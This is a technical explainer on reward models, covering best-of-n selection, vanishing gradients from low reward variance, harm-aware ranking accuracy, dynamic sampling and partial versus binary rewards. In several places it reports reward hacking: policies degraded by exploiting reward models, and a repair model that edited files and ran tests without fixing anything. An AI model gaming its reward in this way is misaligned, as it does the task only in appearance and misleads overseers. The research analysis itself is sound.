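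By the same reasoning, a majority vote among judges raises the ceiling only if it raises T/F. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority vote of nine calls. On MATH-500, the vote raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so T/F fell slightly. Measured success barely changed. A third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight judges.

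On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct answers by 7%. The success rate rose by 1.2 percentage points with four draws and by 4.8 points with 64.

If a system submits the highest-scoring output instead, only the precision of the top scores matters, and it may be higher or lower than the average among accepted outputs. A scorer whose top scores are reliable on one kind of problem can also be a poor selector on another. The paper tested this kind of selection with a score from Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, depending on n, while selection by judges reached about 81%. On GPQA, the top Weaver score was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

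All of these rates also depend on the policy that writes the outputs. When Vicuna-7B wrote programs for the HumanEval coding benchmark, 1.5% of its wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. Reward models also accepted more wrong answers from a larger model, but only because they gave its answers higher scores overall. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong MATH-500 answers more often from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when the threshold was set separately for each Llama model to accept 90% of its correct answers. Such a shift in scores would affect rejection sampling with a fixed threshold but not best-of-n.

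The formula assumes that draws for the same prompt are independent and ignores near-duplicate answers. It also treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. When a wrong answer is worse, as it is in many applications, extra attempts lose their value sooner. Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the best number of attempts is often below 10, because with more attempts the harm from false accepts outweighs the benefit of finding more correct answers.

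### When answers are better or worse, not right or wrong

The quality of essays, advice and conversation is a matter of degree, so an ROC curve doesn't fully describe a scorer that judges them. Theorists have instead assumed the scorer is accurate on average and studied what best-of-n can then guarantee.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n with a good target policy that is not too far from the original model, assuming that the scorer's mean squared error is small on the original model's outputs. It measures distance by chi-squared divergence, which is large when the target relies on outputs that the original model rarely produces, also described as poor "coverage" of the target's outputs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) summarises the finding that best-of-n is suboptimal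 under these assumptions and exploits the scorer's errors when n is large.

A large n is risky because it can magnify the scorer's errors. Best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the returned outputs can be up to n times that on typical outputs. The average overestimate can therefore be up to √n times the typical root-mean-square error. If the typical root-mean-square error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scorer could overrate the answers from best-of-16 by as much as 0.4 on average.

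A few large errors can make best-of-n fail often, even when the scorer's overall error is small. Suppose that 1% of outputs are worthless and should score 0 but get a score of 1, and that the scorer rates all the others correctly, below 1. The root-mean-square error is only 0.1, but best-of-100 returns a worthless output 63% of the time.

Reducing n limits this damage, but best-of-n may then miss the rare good outputs that the target policy favours. The best n lies in between. Huang and colleagues show that even with the best n, best-of-n can perform worse than another method could guarantee.

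Their alternative is a form of pessimism, in that it distrusts high scores on outputs that it would have to make much more likely. It looks for the policy that maximises

average score − (β/2) × (chi-squared divergence from the original model)

The solution multiplies the original probability of each output by (r − c)/β, or by zero if its score r is below c. The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. An implementation can estimate c from the scores of the sampled outputs and then choose among them with these weights. This multiplier grows linearly with the score, whereas the one from a KL penalty grows exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1, no output can become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely, however many draws the system makes. At β = 0.1, the worthless outputs in the example would make up at most 11% of the answers.

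This protection has not made much difference in experiments. Sriraman and Block report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly gave better results than the pessimistic method or needed fewer samples. Huang and colleagues had themselves proved an exception for right-or-wrong rewards, where best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal.

Sriraman and Block argue that small squared error is the wrong assumption, because squared error depends on the scale of the scores, which best-of-n ignores. Reward models also learn from comparisons, so there may be no true numerical score for them to match. Sriraman and Block instead assume a small pairwise error, which is how often the scorer's order for two typical outputs differs from the true order. A tie in only one of the two orders counts as half a difference. They judge the result by win rate, the chance that the returned output beats a fresh output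 from the original model.

Under these assumptions, the paper proves that best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen, and that the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse on win rate. Too large an n can still lead to exploitation, so the paper proposes another penalised version of best-of-n, whose guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

The scorer ranks the winner of best-of-n above a fresh output with probability n/(n + 1). The true win rate can be lower than this by at most n times the pairwise error, for the same reason as with squared error. If the scorer misorders 1% of pairs, the win rate at n = 9 is at least 81%. If it misorders 20%, the guaranteed win rate is below the 50% of a random choice for every n.

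Real scorers often misorder 20% of pairs or more and still improve results, so their errors can't all be where they would do the most harm. But neither squared error nor pairwise error shows where the errors are, because both average over typical outputs. The ROC analysis is more precise because it measures the top of the ranking directly, though it requires correctness labels and enough high-scoring outputs to estimate the ROC curve's slope there.

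The choice between average quality and win rate also matters because win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one equally, as one loss each. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in average quality, whereas a small squared error does if the target policy is close enough to the original model. Win rate may be the natural goal for a chatbot competing on user preference. But in medical advice, one terrible answer can outweigh many slightly better ones, so selecting answers with a scorer that has a low pairwise error could still be dangerous.

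## Why can a perfectly accurate reward model train a model slowly?

In best-of-n, no scorer can do better than one that puts every pair of outputs in the right order, but such a scorer may not be the best for policy gradient training. In the earlier four-output example, the policy trained far more slowly with the perfect ranker than with a flawed scorer, because the perfect ranker's scores were so close together. Razin and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) proved theorems about how this effect changes training time and tested it on language models.

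### Close scores give a weak gradient

Each output contributes to the policy gradient in proportion to its probability and to the gap between its score and the average score. If all the likely outputs score about the same, their gaps are small. An unlikely output may have a large gap, but its low probability keeps its contribution small. Small changes to the weights then barely change the average score, even when that score is very low.

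Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had already proved a version of this for single prompts. For scores between −1 and 1, they showed that

length of the gradient ≤ 6 × L × J × V^(1/3)

where V is the reward variance for the prompt, L is the output length in tokens, and J limits how strongly a change in the weights can move the policy's logits.

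The proof picks a cutoff c and splits outputs into those that score within c of the average and those that don't. The first group contributes at most 2LJc in total. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean, the second group has a total probability of at most V/c², so it contributes at most 4LJV/c². Setting c to V^(1/3) makes both limits multiples of V^(1/3), and their sum is the bound. A similar bound holds for PPO.

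The 2023 paper also found this problem in practice, when Razin and colleagues tested GPT-2 and T5-base, two small language models, on GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks. In three of its seven datasets, many prompts had almost no reward variance under the initial model, even though the average reward was low. Reinforcement learning barely raised the reward on these prompts. A higher learning rate, a different temperature and a bonus for varied outputs were not enough to fix this. Supervised training on example answers worked better, probably because it changes which outputs are likely and so spreads out their scores. For some datasets, a short supervised phase on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

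### A lower bound on training time

A weak gradient at the start does not settle the matter, because the gradient might strengthen after a few updates. The 2025 paper proves that it can't do so quickly. Suppose the aim is to raise the average reward on some prompt by a fixed amount. The time this takes, t, satisfies

t ≥ C / V^(1/3)

where V is now the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the desired gain, the KL coefficient, the output length and J. The result holds whichever reward one uses to measure progress, including the ground truth.

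The proof first extends the gradient bound to the score minus the KL penalty. At the start, the policy equals its reference, so the penalty is zero and the bound depends only on the variance of the scores, V. This variance can grow no faster than a constant times V^(4/3), so if it starts small, it stays small and the gradient stays weak for a time proportional to 1/V^(1/3). In that time the weights cannot move far, so no average reward can change much.

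If every gap between scores shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the variance V shrinks by a factor of a million and the minimum time rises 100-fold. For a tabular policy, in which each output has its own independent logit, the paper has a stronger bound, proportional to 1/V^(1/2), so the minimum time rises 1,000-fold.

Neither bound predicts how long a real training run will take. C contains the factor 1/(8L²J²), and 8L² alone is about two million for outputs of 512 tokens, so training may take far longer than the minimum. The theorems also assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

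This theorem also doesn't guarantee fast progress when variance is high. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on multimodal reasoning models, gives a partial converse for a basic policy-gradient algorithm, in which the expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. But this improvement is in the score used for training, which may differ from the quality one wants.

### An almost always wrong scorer can be faster

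The lower bound on training time depends on the variance of the reward model's scores, not on its accuracy, so a reward model that ranks every output correctly can still train a model arbitrarily slowly. Razin and colleagues construct one that gives every output a score between 0 and 1/T, in the right order. The variance of its scores is at most 1/T², and the time the ground-truth reward takes to rise is at least proportional to T, which can be any number.

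They compare the perfectly accurate scorer with one that gives 1 to a single good output and very low scores to all the others, which it ranks in reverse order of quality. With 1,000 possible outputs, this scorer orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Yet training with it takes time at most proportional to 1/π0(y), where π0(y) is the good output's initial probability. Only the good output scores above average, so training shifts probability only to that output.

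With best-of-n, the perfect ranker would do better than the inaccurate scorer, the opposite of the result in training. If the good output has a 1% chance of appearing in each draw, 16 draws include it 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, the inaccurate scorer picks the worst output available, while the perfect ranker always picks the best.

A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. At each level, some scorers train a model quickly and others slowly, so high accuracy does not itself cause slow training.

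"Quickly" is relative, though, because any particular long answer from a real language model has a tiny initial probability, which would make 1/π0(y) extremely large. The proof uses a tabular policy, which must learn about every output separately, so the theorem does not cover how a neural network learns about similar outputs together.

### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on example answers and then trained it on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, served as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on pairs of outputs that ArmoRM had labelled. The share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy's own outputs was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%, depending on the reward model, and the remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback. A sixth scorer used ArmoRM's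 scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, so it ranked outputs perfectly but separated them poorly.

The researchers trained with RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other outputs for the same prompt from each output's score and does not divide by the standard deviation. They used two outputs per prompt. To compare the scorers fairly, they first rescaled each one to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 outputs from 500 prompts.

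| Scorer | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Reward model, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed perfect ranker | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

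The compressed ranker raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (each covering half of the prompts), even training on the uncompressed ground truth raised it less than training on one of the reward models. The gain in ground-truth reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with on-policy accuracy. The correlation was highest, at 0.940, with a simple average of variance and accuracy.

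More accurate reward models did better in longer training. Over six epochs, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner when training used learned reward models, and reward hacking could make it fall. Policies trained with accurate scorers also reached any given level of ground-truth reward with less KL divergence from the initial policy.

The rescaling gives every scorer a total variance of about 1, so each variance in the table is roughly the share of the total that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For the ground truth, this share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which RLOO subtracts.

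The five trained reward models cannot show whether variance or accuracy matters more, because variance and on-policy accuracy rank them in the same order and have a correlation of 0.999. The negative correlation between accuracy and progress comes from the compressed ranker, which the researchers built for the purpose. The slow start of the ground truth is more convincing evidence, because nobody had compressed its scores.

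Repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B gave weaker results. The table shows correlations with the gain in ground-truth reward after one epoch.

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
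| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled by within-prompt spread | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

Variance still predicted the rise in the training score in all of these experiments, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98. In the repeats, variance alone predicted the ground truth poorly, but the combined measure still predicted it in all but one. The five reward models in that experiment had very similar variances, so differences in variance could explain little. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only six scorers.

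A formula in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, suggests why variance and accuracy work better together. Early in training, any property of the outputs changes roughly in proportion to its covariance with the score among answers to the same prompt. If the property is ground-truth reward, this covariance equals

(correlation of score and truth) × (spread of the scores) × (spread of the truth)

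The covariance between scores and quality is near zero when a scorer ranks outputs perfectly but gives them nearly identical scores, and also when its scores vary widely but are unrelated to quality.

Wang and colleagues used the formula to forecast the effects of editing reward models, then tested the forecasts with 54 training runs. Over the first 30 steps, the forecasts ranked the edits by their effect on ground-truth reward almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But when the artificial edits were ranked by how far the score outpaced the ground truth, the order had reversed by step 200, although the order of real reward-model upgrades had not. Correlations after one epoch, like those in the Pythia experiment, may therefore not hold in long runs.

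### The better scorer depends on the starting policy

Reward variance depends on both the scorer and the policy. Razin and colleagues illustrate this with two scorers, P and Q. Scorer P gives 1 to one good output, p, and −1 to everything else. Scorer Q does the same for another good output, q. If a policy produces p fairly often but almost never produces q, training it with P is fast, while training it with Q can be arbitrarily slow. For a policy that produces q but not p, Q is the better choice. In the theorem, all the policies start with the same average quality, so initial quality doesn't explain the difference in speed.

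They then looked for this effect with four public reward models. The table gives the rise in ground-truth reward after two epochs of RLOO, averaged over three runs. The first row shows each model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | *90.9* | *88.4* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
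| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Each of the three 1B policies did best with a different reward model, though the top two were practically tied for Pythia-1B. Results for the three larger policies support the theorem less. They all did best with the reward model that also leads on RewardBench, and for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the differences between reward models were within the run-to-run variation.

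High reward variance is not enough for effective training if the reward model is inaccurate. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most every time. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' outputs, and it never produced the largest gain in ground-truth reward.

The researchers repeated the 1B runs with GRPO. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was again best for Pythia-1B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but for Llama-3.2-1B all four results fell between 0.274 and 0.290, too close to tell apart. These runs are probably weak evidence about variance, because the paper lists two outputs per prompt for its policy-gradient runs, and normalisation in groups of two keeps only which output scored higher.

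Later studies agree that accuracy is a poor guide to training, but in some of them the policy got worse, whereas a lack of reward variance would only have slowed its improvement. Across 13 reward models and four policies, Shang and colleagues found that several versions of ranking accuracy correlated below 0.4 with the gain in ground-truth reward. In *R-Align* (2026), two language-model judges had similar accuracy on benchmarks, yet training with one steadily improved the policy while training with the other made it worse. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), the reward models performed about equally well in best-of-n, but under PPO two of them soon degraded the policy through reward hacking.

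### Scale and separation

If a scorer compresses all of its scores by the same factor, a higher learning rate or the Adam optimiser can make up for the low variance. This uniform compression is the only defect of the perfect ranker with scores between 0 and 1/T.

Scale alone doesn't seem to explain the Pythia results, however. Razin and colleagues report that the trends persisted when they changed the learning rate and, in preliminary tests, when they multiplied the scores by a constant. One reason may be that the compressed ranker shrinks its scores on only half of the prompts, so multiplying all scores by 1,000 would repair that half but make the gradients on the other half enormous. Adam has the same limitation, as the 2023 paper explains. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little variance still contribute little compared with the others.

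Group normalisation works on each prompt separately, so it would cancel the factor of 0.001 almost completely. With GRPO and more than two outputs per prompt, the compressed ranker should therefore train a policy about as fast as the ground truth does. The paper doesn't include this run, which would test how much the slow-training result matters for algorithms that normalise.

A harder case is a scorer that gives nearly equal scores to the likely outputs and high scores only to outputs that the policy almost never produces. Razin and colleagues note that their theorem also covers perfect rankers of this kind. Such a scorer may already use the whole range from −1 to 1, in which case multiplying every score by the same factor can't widen the gaps between likely outputs without exceeding that range. Group normalisation widens those gaps in every group that lacks the rare outputs. This helps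 if the gaps reflect real differences in quality, as a perfect ranker's do, but in a learned reward model they may be mostly noise.

| Problem | Higher learning rate or Adam | Group normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| All scores compressed equally | Fixes it | Fixes it |
| Scores compressed on some prompts | Does not fix it | Fixes it |
| Gaps between likely outputs smaller than the scorer's noise | Does not fix it | Magnifies the noise |
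| All sampled outputs tied | Does not fix it | Does not fix it |

A drop in variance therefore isn't always a loss of information. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that merging a rubric's categories into one score gave a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.18 for completeness alone and 0.20 for instruction following, and concludes that merging weakens the learning signal. But averaging scores that don't rise and fall together always reduces their variance, and group normalisation would remove the part of the reduction that is only a change of scale.

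Researchers have not settled how to train a reward model that separates likely outputs better. Razin and colleagues suggest encouraging larger margins between preferred and rejected answers when training it.

### When every output gets the same reward

Exact ties are common with 0/1 verifiers. If all the outputs in a group pass, or all fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group costs as much to generate as any other but teaches the policy nothing. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups "silent". If each output passes independently with probability p, a group of G outputs is silent with probability

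p^G + (1 − p)^G

In a group of 16 outputs, the chance that all get the same pass/fail reward is practically zero when the success rate p is 50%, 19% when p is 10% or 90%, and 85% when p is 1% or 99%. Groups with no training signal therefore come mostly from prompts that are very easy or very hard for the current policy. As the policy improves, more prompts become easy and a growing share of each batch is wasted.

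*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses this with "dynamic sampling". The system generates a group of outputs for each prompt, discards groups that are all correct or all wrong, and continues with new prompts until the batch is full. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B with 16 outputs per prompt and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Adding dynamic sampling to their other changes raised the score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change. They added the changes one after another, so the gain might have been different in another order.

 

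The filter makes each update more useful but also requires more outputs. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the cost of a simpler scheme, which samples one prompt until it has at least one success and one failure. The expected number of samples is

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

This is 3 when p is 50% and 100 when p is 1% or 99%. The paper also warns that reports usually count only the learning steps, although there can be several times as many sampling steps, for example five times. *DAPO* had already argued that the extra samples need not slow training, because the longest outputs usually account for most of the generation time, and its own run reached the same performance faster with the filter.

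Filtering also changes which prompts the policy learns from. At a pass rate of 1%, it discards 85% of groups of 16, so the hardest prompts rarely contribute. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards prompts of middling difficulty, and instead gives hard prompts more samples. At the same pass rate, 300 samples would include a correct answer 95% of the time. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), by contrast, uses the V^(−1/3) bound to argue for giving more samples to the small set of prompts where variance is already high.

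*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises an objection to dynamic sampling by proving that, on hard prompts, it amplifies the average advantage of wrong answers more than that of right ones. With p at 1% and groups of 16, the factor is about 7 for wrong answers and almost exactly 1 for right ones. This happens because most wrong answers were in all-wrong groups, where their advantage was zero, and the filter removes those groups from the average. Within each remaining group, the advantages still add up to zero, and the group's update is the same as before. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that the filter makes the policy learn the wrong thing.

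*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a less favourable result. With groups of eight, accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the one without it. The paper attributes this to filtering, which it says can remove the correct answers to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. But DAPO's rule keeps or discards whole groups, so the cause of the decline remains unclear.

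## Which scoring errors harm training, and which do not?

Ranking accuracy counts every misordered pair equally. Shang and colleagues show that in policy-gradient training, some of these mistakes slow learning, some have almost no effect, and some speed it up. The effect depends mainly on how likely the policy is to produce the output and whether the output's score is above or below the policy's current average. The same mistakes affect best-of-n differently, so an error that helps training can make a scorer worse at selection.

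### How an output gains probability

Each output y has a logit, and its probability π(y) is e raised to that logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all outputs. Suppose the logit of y goes up by a tiny amount δ. The probability of y rises by δ × π(y) × (1 − π(y)), and every other output u loses δ × π(y) × π(u). Adding up the effects on the policy's average score V gives

change in V = δ × π(y) × (r(y) − V)

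Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect on V. For output y, that effect is π(y) × (r(y) − V), the output's current probability times its advantage. This is the rate used in the earlier four-output example.

Because the probabilities of all outputs sum to one, an output gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average across outputs. An excellent but rare output can therefore lose probability to a common one that is merely good, even if its own logit rises.

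### A mediocre output can trap the policy

Shang and colleagues simulate this with five outputs. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. In one version, the policy starts with the probabilities below. The table compares training on the true rewards with training on a scorer that wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1.

| Output | Probability | True reward | Logit's rate of change | Flawed score | Logit's rate of change |
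|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre output's logit rises eight times as fast as the best output's, so the best output immediately starts to lose probability. If we follow the equations further, its probability falls to about 0.02% and needs more than 30,000 units of training time to reach 90%. With the flawed scorer, it reaches 90% in about 15 units.

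The policy stays stuck on the mediocre output because, once it produces almost nothing else, the average score is close to 0.8. The best output then has an advantage of only 0.2, which is multiplied by its tiny probability. Reward variance at the start would not have predicted this, since it is 0.82 for the true rewards and 0.19 for the flawed scorer. The variance of the true rewards collapses only later.

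Group normalisation doesn't remove the trap either. In a very large group, dividing the gradient by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves but not the path it takes, so the best output's probability would still fall to about 0.02%. Only about one in 300 groups of 16 would then contain it.

 

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) had already shown the basic effect in a simulated policy with three actions. When the policy started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When it started with 1%, 5% and 94%, it first moved towards a suboptimal action.

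Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If the best output starts with probability p, training on the true rewards takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), while training with the mediocre output underscored takes at most a constant times 1/p. Constants aside, the ratio of these bounds grows only as p^(−1/13), which is about 3 when p is one in a million. The theorem therefore guarantees a much smaller slowdown than the simulation shows. Its conditions are also strict, and for the rewards above they require p to be below about one in a million.

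### The same errors in training and in selection

The following errors have different effects in training because the push on each output is π(y) × (r(y) − V). Best-of-n depends instead on which outputs appear among the n draws.

| Scoring error | Effect on training | Effect on best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | Can make the policy converge on the bad output | Returns the bad output whenever it has the top score among the draws |
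| A common bad output gets a middling score | Can stall the policy on the bad output | Matters only when no better-scoring output appears |
| A common mediocre output scores too low | Can speed up learning | Costs quality when no better output appears |
| Two outputs with below-average scores are in the wrong order | Little, since training pushes both logits down | Matters only when every draw scores that low |
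| A very rare output has the wrong score | Little at first | Matters once n is large enough to draw it |

The first error is ordinary reward hacking, which hurts both reranking and training. The second is the trap with a worse output. Suppose the output that scores 0.8 in the example is really worth −1. During training, the model would produce it almost exclusively for a very long time. Best-of-n would lose nothing, because it still selects the best output whenever that output appears, and the alternatives are all equally bad when it doesn't.

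Underscoring the mediocre output has the opposite effect. In best-of-n the flawed scorer can't tell it from the bad outputs, so whenever the best output is missing, the choice is random. The average true reward of the returned output is then:

| n | True rewards as scores | Mediocre output underscored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

So the scorer that trains this policy far faster is much worse for reranking when n is small. The difference nearly disappears by n = 64, when the draws include the best output 96% of the time.

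Reranking and training are both mostly unaffected by scoring errors among below-average outputs, so these errors do little to distinguish the two uses. They can still do harm if the best output gets a below-average score, because training then makes that output less likely and best-of-n rarely returns it.

Shang and colleagues bound how far scoring errors on rare outputs can divert training. In one example, scores are wrong by at most 2 and output features have length 1. The bound then keeps the policy within 1% of the one that the true rewards would have produced only if the misscored outputs start with a total probability below about one in 2 million for one unit of training time, or one in 50 billion for two units. The guarantee therefore covers only the early part of training. Best-of-n has no such early protection, since a rare bad output with the top score reaches the user as soon as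 it is drawn.

### When the mediocre output helps

The analysis assumes a linear softmax policy, in which each output has a fixed list of features and its logit is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only the weights, whereas a language model's features also change during training. The theorems also assume exact gradients and a single prompt, though simulations with gradients estimated from samples showed the same trap.

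So far, the outputs have had unrelated features. When features overlap, a push on one output also moves the others, in proportion to the inner product of their features. In the example, an inner product of 0.7 between the best and the mediocre output would raise the best output's initial rate from 0.05 to 0.33, so its probability would grow from the start. An inner product of −0.7 would lower the rate to −0.23 and make the trap worse.

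Shang and colleagues prove that underscoring a mediocre output can backfire when it is very similar to the best one. Training against the mediocre output then also holds back the best output, and the policy may never reach it. When the two outputs have opposed features, some starting policies never get past the mediocre output, even with the true rewards. A proof with one gap plausibly shares most of its features with a complete proof, so giving it a decent score may help. An evasive answer probably has less in common with a good one. Deliberate underscoring is risky because these similarities can't be determined from the scores alone.

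### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use the theory to modify ranking accuracy. Each test example has one preferred answer and one or more worse ones. Plain accuracy counts the example as correct if the preferred answer scores highest. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

highest score among the worse answers < max(score of the preferred answer, policy's average score)

Suppose the policy's average score on a prompt is 0.5, and the scorer gives the preferred answer 0.3 and the worse one 0.4. Plain accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would push the worse answer down anyway. If the worse answer had scored 0.6, both measures would count an error. Harm-aware accuracy is arguably too lenient when the scorer puts an excellent answer below average, because it doesn't count that as an error either.

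To test it, the researchers used the runs mentioned earlier, with 13 reward models and four policies. They trained with RLOO on about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts, sampling four outputs per prompt, and again used ArmoRM as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in ground-truth reward better than plain accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to examples with more likely answers did not consistently help, although the theory suggests that errors on unlikely outputs matter less.

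A developer would care most about whether the measure helps them choose a good reward model. We can check this directly from the published results by calculating how much of the best available gain they would lose by choosing the most accurate one.

| Starting policy | Loss when choosing by plain accuracy | Loss when choosing by harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26% | 0% |
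| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3% | 3% |

Both perfect choices are the same reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, so they are weaker evidence than two independent successes would be. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the new measure changed the accuracy of only three of the 13 reward models, by at most 0.4 percentage points, presumably because this untuned model's average score is so low that few test answers fall below it.

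Neither plain accuracy nor harm-aware accuracy predicted the worst failure. The reward model internlm2-1.8b-reward has a plain accuracy of 83%, and its harm-aware accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was 85%, in the middle of the 13 reward models. But training on it lowered that policy's ground-truth reward by 1.945, and a GPT judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's less than 1% of the time. The same reward model gave OLMo-2-1B-SFT the largest gain of all 13, at 0.281.

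### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

Designers of verifiable rewards face the same problem when an output meets only some requirements. They can give it partial credit, which produces a middling score, or use a binary reward, which deliberately scores it too low.

Shang and colleagues compared partial and binary rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, sampling 96 outputs per prompt. They added a pair of instructions from the IFBench benchmark to ordinary prompts. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The partial reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the binary reward gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

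When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the binary reward could teach it both. When it initially followed the two about equally often, either reward tended to work.

Suppose a prompt contains an easy instruction that the model follows half the time and a hard one that it follows 1% of the time, independently. With partial credit of half a point per instruction, the average score is 0.255, and the total push towards responses that follow only the easy instruction is 33 times the push towards responses that follow both. A binary reward that requires both gives no push towards the half-right responses. But only 38% of groups of 96 responses would contain a fully correct one, so learning depends on finding enough of them.

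The experiment had this weakness too. In the uneven setting, the model learned both instructions from the binary reward in only about half of the runs and learned neither in the rest. With some other uneven pairs, it learned both quickly from partial credit even when the binary reward failed. Initial probabilities are therefore an imperfect guide to which reward will work.

If the policy never succeeds, a binary reward can't teach it anything. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied such a case with a family of synthetic programming puzzles that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts. Training on the binary reward produced no improvement. Training on the share of tests passed made progress for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with less than 0.01% of programs passing every test. When a short phase of this partial credit was followed by the binary reward,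 the full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch and then climbed to nearly 100%. Partial credit made full solutions possible, but the policy produced them reliably only after training on the binary reward.

Partial credit also has to measure progress towards the real goal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to repair software, with extra points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a patch. The extra points eliminated groups in which every output scored zero, but the model learned to edit more files and run more tests without fixing anything. Even the share of tests passed can mislead, since it weights easy and hard tests equally. *Beyond Binary* (2026) attributes a bias in training to this equal weighting and proposes weighting the tests differently.

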